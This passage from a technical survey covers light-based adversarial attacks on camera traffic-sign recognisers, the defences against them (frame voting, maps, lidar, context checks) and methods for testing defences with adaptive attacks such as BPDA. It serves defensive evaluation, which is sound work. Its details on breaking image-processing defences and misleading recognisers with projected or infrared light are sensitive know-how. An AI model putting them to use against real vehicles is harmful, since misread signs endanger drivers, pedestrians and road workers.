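A beam or shadow that covers the whole sign also covers the helpful pattern, so the pattern has to remain recognisable under the same light. The method also creates a new risk, because an attacker could take a pattern that makes networks classify a sign as "stop" and stick it on a speed limit sign.

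Changing the sign's surface could also weaken some attacks. When an attacker's light reflects off the sign, the change it makes in the image is proportional to the surface's reflectance. A clear coating that absorbed a total of 90% of near-infrared light on its way in and out would reduce the effect of an infrared lamp or laser to a tenth, without changing the visible colours. It would not help against a display in front of the sign, which shines straight into the camera, or against ink painted on top of the coating.

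Cars can read magnetic or radio markings without a camera. A magnetic marker in the road surface can hold a simple code that a sensor under the car reads. A radio tag on the sign can transmit a longer message, such as the sign's type, position and period of validity. The road authority could add a digital signature that cars can check but only the authority can produce. If someone copied a genuine tag onto another sign, the position in the message would be wrong. An attacker could still jam the signal or remove the tag, so the car would still need its camera.

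All these measures depend on the owner of the sign, usually a public road authority, so a carmaker cannot adopt them alone. The owner would have to modify a very large number of signs, keep temporary ones up to date and agree on a standard with carmakers, who would have to fit the receivers. Defensive patterns might also need replacing when carmakers introduce new recognisers. Until most signs had the markings, a car could not infer anything from a missing tag.

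### Voting over several frames

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second, so a sign that can be read from 40 metres to 10 metres away is readable for about 2.2 seconds, or 65 frames at 30 frames per second.

The simplest way to combine them is to take a majority vote. Suppose that the recogniser misreads 30% of frames and that all the wrong answers agree. A vote over five frames fails if three or more are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

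10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Voting across five frames cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%, but if the frames are identical, the rate stays at 30%. A steady light on a sign may produce nearly identical frames.

Voting also makes matters worse once the recogniser misreads more than half the frames. The table assumes independent errors and wrong answers that agree.

| Misread frames | Wrong majority of 5 | Wrong majority of 15 |
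|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

Developers can estimate how much independent evidence a series of frames contains with a standard formula:

effective number of frames = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. With ρ = 0.5, 65 frames carry about as much information as two independent frames, and with ρ = 0.1, about as much as nine.

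In 28 of the 35 results that Kühr and colleagues report from drive-by tests of the rotating display, the network misread more than half of the frames. A majority vote over all frames of an approach would therefore have failed in up to 28 cases, and in somewhat fewer if the wrong answers differed from one another. It would have helped ConvNeXt base on four of its five runs and ResNet-50 on three, because these networks misread fewer frames.

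Giving more weight to close frames might help, since they show the sign in more detail. This would have worked for many of the networks that misread the stop sign at 20 metres but not at 5. However, some networks misread the "30" sign at 5 metres as well. Close frames are also less useful for a stop sign, because a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A correct reading in the last 10 metres would come too late for the car to stop at the sign.

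A second camera behind the same windscreen offers limited protection because both cameras would often make the same mistake. Sato and colleagues found that their laser attack stayed highly effective when the camera moved sideways by up to 1 metre.

### Changes during the approach

Software can also check whether a sign's class changes as the car approaches, because a painted sign cannot turn from "50" into "stop". Yuan and colleagues switched on their ultraviolet lamp for one particular vehicle. The recogniser sometimes read the sign correctly while the car was still far away and misread it only later. A change like this is a good reason to distrust the second reading, except on electronic signs, which can change legitimately.

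This check fails if the misreading starts early and stays the same, as it did in the infrared video by Zimmer and colleagues. They expect checks for consistency over time to have a limited effect on their attack.

Other methods compare an object's class with its movement. *That Person Moves Like a Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes how an object's movement can reveal that a network has mislabelled a car as a person. But movement cannot distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, because both stand still and their movement in the image is the same. Zimmer and colleagues make a similar point about methods that use texture or interactions between objects, since traffic signs have similar textures and generally do not interact with anything.

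### Maps and remembered signs

High-definition maps list the position and type of each sign. Yuan and colleagues recommend them as a defense against fluorescent ink attacks because most signs stay the same for years and light cannot alter a stored record. They expect map providers to update the record from official announcements, but acknowledge that updates can be late and that cars still need sensors for unexpected road conditions. Zimmer and colleagues add that map data is often missing or outdated for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones.

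When map and camera disagree, the car has to decide which is more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, the map lists a limit of 80 and the camera reads 20. Suppose that 98% of signs listed as "80" are still "80" and that 0.5% have become "20". The recogniser reads a real "20" correctly 95% of the time and mistakes an "80" for a "20" once in 1,000 times. The odds in favour of "20" are then

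(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 4.8

The car would calculate a probability of about 83% that the sign is a "20", despite the map. This is reasonable in ordinary conditions, but under attack the recogniser may make this mistake almost every time. If the car assumed a misreading rate of 2% instead, it would follow the map, but it would also miss many genuine changes.

A simpler rule is to obey the stricter of the two sources. The car would stop if either the map or the camera indicated a stop sign, and it would follow the lower of two speed limits. An attacker could no longer make it speed up where the map was correct, but could still make it slow down. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car would brake if it read "20" where the map lists "80", which could be dangerous on a fast road.

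This rule fails for temporary signs. For example, a roadworks sign may lower a road's usual limit from 100 to 60. If light makes the recogniser read the sign as "100", the camera and the outdated map give the same wrong limit, so the car detects no conflict. The people at risk include the road workers.

A car can also store signs from earlier journeys or receive reports from other cars. Yuan and colleagues suggest cooperation between vehicles as future work. These records work well against an attacker who targets one vehicle, because cars that passed at other times will have read the sign correctly. They may be more current than a map, but they do not help with a sign that no car has passed before. If an attacker leaves a light on for days, the false reading can enter the shared record. The system would also have to guard against false reports.

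### Lidar and context

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and can confirm that a flat object of a certain shape stands at the roadside. It supplies its own light, so a shadow or projector has little effect on the shape it measures. At 40 metres, a scanner with one beam every 0.1 degrees places its points about 7 centimetres apart, so a sign 60 centimetres wide would be only eight or nine points across. This may be enough to tell an octagonal stop sign from a circular speed limit sign, but not to read the digits.

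*You Can't See Me* (2023) describes laser attacks that hide real obstacles from lidar. Some cars have no lidar, and Zimmer and colleagues cite recent Tesla models as an example of camera-only systems.

Context checks test whether a detected object makes sense where it is. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) covers "phantoms", projected images of signs or people that may appear too briefly for a driver to notice. The defence uses several small networks, each assessing a different property of the object, such as its brightness, surface, surroundings or depth. Another network combines their outputs.

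A phantom sign consists entirely of light, so it may have the texture of a wall or appear in the middle of a tree. A light patch on a real sign is harder to expose this way because the sign has a real surface, a sensible location and the right depth. Only the brightness check is likely to detect anything unusual. An infrared or fluorescent patch could look quite different from the projections the researchers designed these checks for, so developers would have to retest the checks on such patches.

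Software can also compare the sign's meaning with the road. A limit of 120 km/h is implausible in a narrow residential street, as is a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. This check could catch some of the most dangerous mistakes, such as reading a "30" sign in a town as the highest limit. It would not catch a "50" read as "70" on a road where both are common. Roadworks are again the hardest case, because a genuine temporary sign may require drivers to stop or slow down where they normally would not have to.

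## Testing a claim of universal protection

A claim that a module protects a recogniser against any light patch needs a test that could prove it wrong. SafeSign's developers ran no adaptive attack, and LAMDA's used attacked images designed against fixed networks, so neither set of results is such a test. A stricter procedure has eight steps:

1. State the set of attacks D that the claim covers and what the attacker knows.
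2. Freeze the defence, including its thresholds and settings.
3. Test it on whole families of attack that played no part in its design.
4. Run adaptive attacks against the frozen defence.
5. Repeat the tests with light on real signs.
6. Measure clean accuracy, including in ordinary shadow and glare.
7. Measure the delay.
8. Report the result for the worst family as well as the mean.

### Fixing the claim and the defence

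Anyone claiming universal protection has to state what the attacker knows, as well as the physical limits of D, such as the strength of the light. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a convincing claim should allow the attacker at least the network's architecture, its training method and the chance to query it. This is a modest assumption for a car, since an attacker can buy the same model of car and show it as many signs as they like. Athalye and colleagues also consider it meaningless to limit the attacker's computing time artificially, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds to calculate instead of one.

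The developers then freeze the code, weights and thresholds. Before the testers reveal any attacks, the developers could publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If the developers change the defence after seeing the results, the attacks used in the test have become development data and the testers need new ones.

### Attack families the developers have not used

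A family here means attacks that change the image by the same physical mechanism. A green laser line tests little that a red one does not, so the testers should hold back whole families rather than just some patterns from each.

In a study of printed patches, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues retrained the patch locator NAPGuard on a large and varied collection of patches. With NAPGuard in place, person detectors reached an average precision of 85% to 86% against five kinds of patch from that collection, but only 73% and 71% against two kinds left out of it. Some of this gap may exist because the omitted attacks were stronger. Retraining still improved average precision against them, from 52% and 50%. Another defence, Adyolo, reached 22% and 38% against the same two attacks after retraining.

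Attacks published after the developers froze the defence are good tests, because nobody can have tuned the defence to them. For SafeSign, which dates from September 2024, these include the rotating infrared display and the retroreflective patches in *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025). *VIPA* describes itself as the first projector attack to work both from different viewpoints and against different classifiers. It would be a harder test than older projections, but SafeSign's developers had already used other projector attacks.

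Developers who need attacked images for training can hold out each attack family in turn. With six families, they would train six versions of the defence, each on a different five, and test each version on the family left out. This measures how well the method works against unfamiliar light. The version they finally sell would probably be trained on all six, so it would still need a test on a seventh.

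### How an adaptive attack works

Unfamiliar attacks still come from people who were not thinking about this particular defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for the light patch d that maximises the loss of the front-end module S and the recogniser f together, L(f(S(A(x, d))), y). The search program calculates how a small change in the light would alter the loss, adjusts the light in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If a step goes outside D, for example by asking for more light than the limit allows, the program moves back to the nearest permitted attack. Each calculation multiplies three slopes:

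slope of the loss = slope of f × slope of S × slope of A

The calculation fails if S has no useful slope, as with bit-depth reduction. With steps 32 levels wide, a brightness of 100 becomes 96, and the output stays at 96 until the input reaches 128. The slope is zero, so the calculated effect of changing the pixel is also zero. Over a wider range, however, the output rises about as fast as the input.

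Athalye and colleagues therefore run the real module forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. This is BPDA, the shortcut mentioned in connection with diffusion purifiers. If the module's output resembles its input, the simplest approximation is an unchanged image:

slope of f(S(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at S(x)

The real module has to stay in the forward calculation. When the researchers used the approximation in both directions, the attack became much weaker or failed.

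If S makes random choices, the slope for one choice may be misleading for the next. The program then averages over n random versions of the module:

average slope = (1/n) × sum of the slopes for the n versions

One random-resizing defence had an accuracy of 32.8% when its developers tested it against an attack that considered only a few fixed choices of size and position. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero with an attack that averaged over the full range of choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction also failed completely once the attack used an approximate gradient.

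When a module repairs an image in many small steps, the slopes can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as the program multiplies them. Here too, an approximation of the whole repair may be enough. PixelDefend, an early purifier, moved each image towards more probable ones before classification. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, and BPDA reduced that figure to 9%.

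### Recognising a weak attack

When an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor. Athalye and colleagues list signs of a poor attack, which carry over to light:

- One large adjustment works better than many small ones.
- An attack with access only to the outputs works better than one with full access.
- Random patterns cause errors where the optimised search finds none.
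- Much stronger light does not raise the success rate.
- Even unlimited light does not succeed every time.

The last of these is an easy check. A projector that turns the whole sign white leaves nothing to read. If a system that uses only the image still identifies most of these signs correctly, the answers must come from something else, such as how the testers grouped the images.

Passing these checks is not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, most of which their developers had already tested with an adaptive attack. It substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 with well-known techniques. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

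They advise keeping the attack simple, including the image-processing steps, and concentrating on the one or two parts the defence cannot work without. They also recommend checking that a higher loss brings the attack closer to success, and trying several search methods, including some that don't use gradients. Imitating a clean image can help against detectors. An attacker might look for light that gives a "30" sign the same features inside the network as an ordinary "80" sign, so that a detector inspecting those features would detect nothing unusual.

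No single attack method worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard package of attacks can therefore expose a bad defence, but passing it does not prove that a defence is good. The strongest evidence comes from testing by an independent team that has the complete code and publishes what it tried. Certification can replace this testing for attacks within a defence's stated set, but certified masking does not cover light across the whole sign.

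*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a field in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break.

### Breaking defences that process the image

Chiang and colleagues applied this method to two front-end defences against patches, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking. Local Gradient Smoothing darkens each pixel according to how sharply it differs from its neighbours:

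repaired pixel = pixel × (1 − λ × sharpness)

The developers had claimed that their defence withstood BPDA. Two of the steps that prepare its sharpness map have no useful slope, but Chiang and colleagues simply included the smoothing in the slope calculation, and the multiplication described above gave the search enough guidance. For Digital Watermarking, they used BPDA and approximated the defence's output with the unchanged image.

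Under the adaptive attack, larger patches reduced accuracy further. With a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, accuracy under Local Gradient Smoothing was 71% when the attacker ignored the defence and 3% when the attacker accounted for it. With Digital Watermarking, accuracy fell from 45% to 5%. The attackers could place patches only in the corners of the photograph, so they did not use the most damaging positions.

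### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues compares 11 defences under the same conditions, with 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 94,000 images. The task is to find people, and most of the patches are designed to hide them. The attacks use printed patches, textures, clothing patterns, stickers and camouflage, but none uses light.

The table covers the nine defences without a certificate. The scores are average precision against fixed attacks that hide people from the detector, and the lowest score is the worst result for any combination of attack and detector. Without a defence, the mean was 30.7%. Zheng and colleagues plot their results against adaptive attacks without listing the values, so the last column describes those results in words.

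| Defence | Mean | Lowest | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened more than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | Weakened |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% | Easy to bypass |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% | Weakened |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easy to bypass |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | Relatively robust |
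| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | Weakened less than NutNet |

NutNet and PAD have almost the same mean score, but their lowest scores are 15 points apart, a gap that a buyer comparing only the means would miss.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences hold up better if they use complex or random models, or look for a property that all patches share. PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, and the researchers could not calculate gradients through that model, so they instead required the patch to blend in with its surroundings, which leaves an attacker less freedom. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. A better attack might do more damage to both defences, because difficulty in calculating gradients also misled the developers whose defences Athalye and colleagues broke.

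The argument about shared properties is stronger. Jedi looks for areas with unusually complex, unpredictable pixels, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. A printed patch that avoids these properties loses much of its power. But a shadow can mislead a recogniser without either property, so these defences may not have the same advantage against light.

The benchmark also found that a defence's accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of how well it protects. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A test of a TSR defence should therefore score the final reading of the sign rather than the mask or the repaired image.

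### From simulated signs to real ones

Most digital tests paste a pattern into an image. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, measured how far this departs from realistic conditions, using 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs from around the world. Their software estimates the angle and lighting of each sign and renders a printed patch to match:

rendered patch = α × patch + β

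α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness, and the software estimates both from the sign's pixels. For comparison, they pasted standard drawings of signs onto random backgrounds, as earlier studies had done. The table gives the attack success rate for a patch 10 inches (25 centimetres) square.

| Detector | Pasted drawings | Real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
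| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarial training | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, adversarial training | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, adversarial training | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple simulation exaggerated the success of every attack in this table, by up to 61 points. On pasted drawings, YOLOF with adversarial training looked no safer than Faster R-CNN without it, although the attack succeeded about a third as often against YOLOF on real signs. Because the error varies, developers cannot correct a synthetic result by subtracting a fixed amount.

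Lighting affected the results more than viewing angle did. Without the lighting adjustment, attack success rates were 23 percentage points higher against YOLOF and 14 points higher against Faster R-CNN. The patches were digital, but Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against photographs of 44 signs with and without a real patch.

A similar tool for projectors and shadows would need a different formula. In the simple model of a lit sign, the clean pixel already contains the gain, the reflectance and the ambient light, so the attacked pixel is

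attacked pixel = clip(clean pixel × (1 + attacking light / ambient light))

If the projector adds half as much light as the sign already receives, a brightness value of 90 becomes 135. Most image files store brightness values on a curved scale, so the software would have to convert those values to a linear scale first. The formula does not cover fluorescent ink, displays or infrared light.

The final test needs light on real signs, however good the simulation is. Light is easier to test than stickers in one way, because testers can film the same sign with the lamp on and off to get a matching clean image for every attacked one. They should record the distance, angle, exposure, camera filter and ambient light. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* is a useful model because it gives the outdoor light levels for its tests,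 which were about 18,000 lux in sunshine, 7,000 under cloud and 80 at night.

Testers can easily replay old recordings through a new defence, but the light patches in them were not designed against it. To run an adaptive attack, testers have to design new patches against that defence and film them. Transfer attacks are no substitute, since Li and colleagues note that projections designed for one classifier often fail against another. Such attacks could fail even if the defence contributed nothing.

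Physical tests can also expose flaws in a defence. In 540 frames that Zheng and colleagues took with a phone, several defences outperformed PAD, which had been among the best in the digital tests. PAD removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

### Ordinary shadow, glare and delay

Clean signs in even light are a weak test of a defence against light patches. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao et al., 2024) reports a 70% attack success rate on GTSRB and LISA for disturbances that imitate natural light, so attacks can be hard to distinguish from ordinary conditions. The clean test should include low sun, wet signs, headlights at night, and shadows from trees, poles and buildings, with a separate result for each.

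Testers should run every image with and without the defence, then separately count the signs that only the undefended recogniser reads correctly and those that only the defended one does. Overall accuracy can conceal errors the defence introduces, because it stays the same if the defence corrects the readings of 20 shaded signs but causes 20 sunlit ones to be misread. If the defence can raise an alarm or refuse to answer, testers should count those cases separately.

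In the 2025 benchmark, the average score on clean images was 92.7% without a defence. SAC left it unchanged, PAD lowered it to 91.4%, and DIFFender lowered it to about 86.6%. The benchmark gives no separate results for shadow or glare.

Testers should measure the whole delay, including the time to collect frames, on hardware similar to the car's. In the benchmark, SAC took 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet took 71, but DIFFender took 12 seconds and PAD about 30. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Testers should also time the defence on attacked images. Certified masking, for example, needs extra rounds when its first predictions differ, so timing it only on clean signs would understate its delay under attack.

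### Reading the results

Suppose that a defence achieves 95% accuracy against each of three families of attack and 60% against a fourth. The mean is

(95 + 95 + 95 + 60) / 4 ≈ 86%

An attacker who can choose will use the fourth family, so the relevant figure is 60%.

Even the 60% accuracy against the most effective family may be too high, because an attacker can choose a different family for each sign. The four families cause errors on 5%, 5%, 5% and 40% of signs. If these groups of signs don't overlap, the attacker succeeds on 55%, and accuracy is 45%. If the largest group includes the other three, the attacker still succeeds on 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this stricter measure, which counts a sign as correct only if the system recognizes it under every attack tried. The result is the worst-case accuracy over those attacks.

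A perfect score also can't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. By the same calculation, showing that a module causes new errors on fewer than one in 1,000 clean signs takes about 3,000 clean signs with no new error.

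The result applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the 3,000 trials used random laser lines, they provide no bound for shadows or for laser lines optimised against the defence. Even if only 0.1% of random patterns succeed, an attacker who tries 3,000 of them offline has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and an optimised search would probably need far fewer tries.

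The trials must be independent too. If 3,000 frames come from 30 drives past a sign and the 100 frames from each drive are nearly identical, the test contains little more than 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The evidence is even weaker when testers count attack families instead of images. Suppose they could draw families at random from all possible ones, and a defence withstood all five that they drew. At 95% confidence, up to 45% of all families could still defeat it. In practice nobody can draw families at random, so a claim to cover unknown kinds of light also needs an argument about why the defence works.

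### A shared benchmark for light patches

As of October 2026, no shared benchmark appears to combine several kinds of light, real signs and adaptive attacks. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, testing shadows, small patches of light and simulated obstructions, but all three are digital. The infrared image set that Zimmer and colleagues released comes from physical tests but covers only one family of light attacks.

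Other recent work on signs concerns printed patterns. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied how well natural-looking printed patches carry over to physical signs. *Dataset B of Paper "Hidden in Plain Signs"* (2026) collects sign images from five public datasets for research on stickers.

A useful benchmark for light patches would need:

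- real signs from several countries, including easily confused ones such as different speed limits
- complete approaches filmed from a moving car, so that testers can assess defences that combine frames
- unprocessed sensor data from several cameras, with and without infrared filters
- matching recordings with the attacking light on and off, and measurements of the ambient light
- added, removed, infrared, reflected and emitted light, at strengths from harmless to destructive
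- ordinary shadow, glare, rain and headlights as a separate clean set
- human readings of the camera images, to show which attacked signs are still legible
- several frozen recognisers, and a reference computer for measuring delay.

The organisers should keep at least one attack family secret and replace it once its results are public, because developers will otherwise tune their defences to it. They would also need to pay or recruit people to attack the leading entries, since recorded images cannot provide an adaptive attack. The ranking should use each defence's result on the family it handles worst, so that small gains against everything else cannot make up for a complete failure against, for example, shadows.
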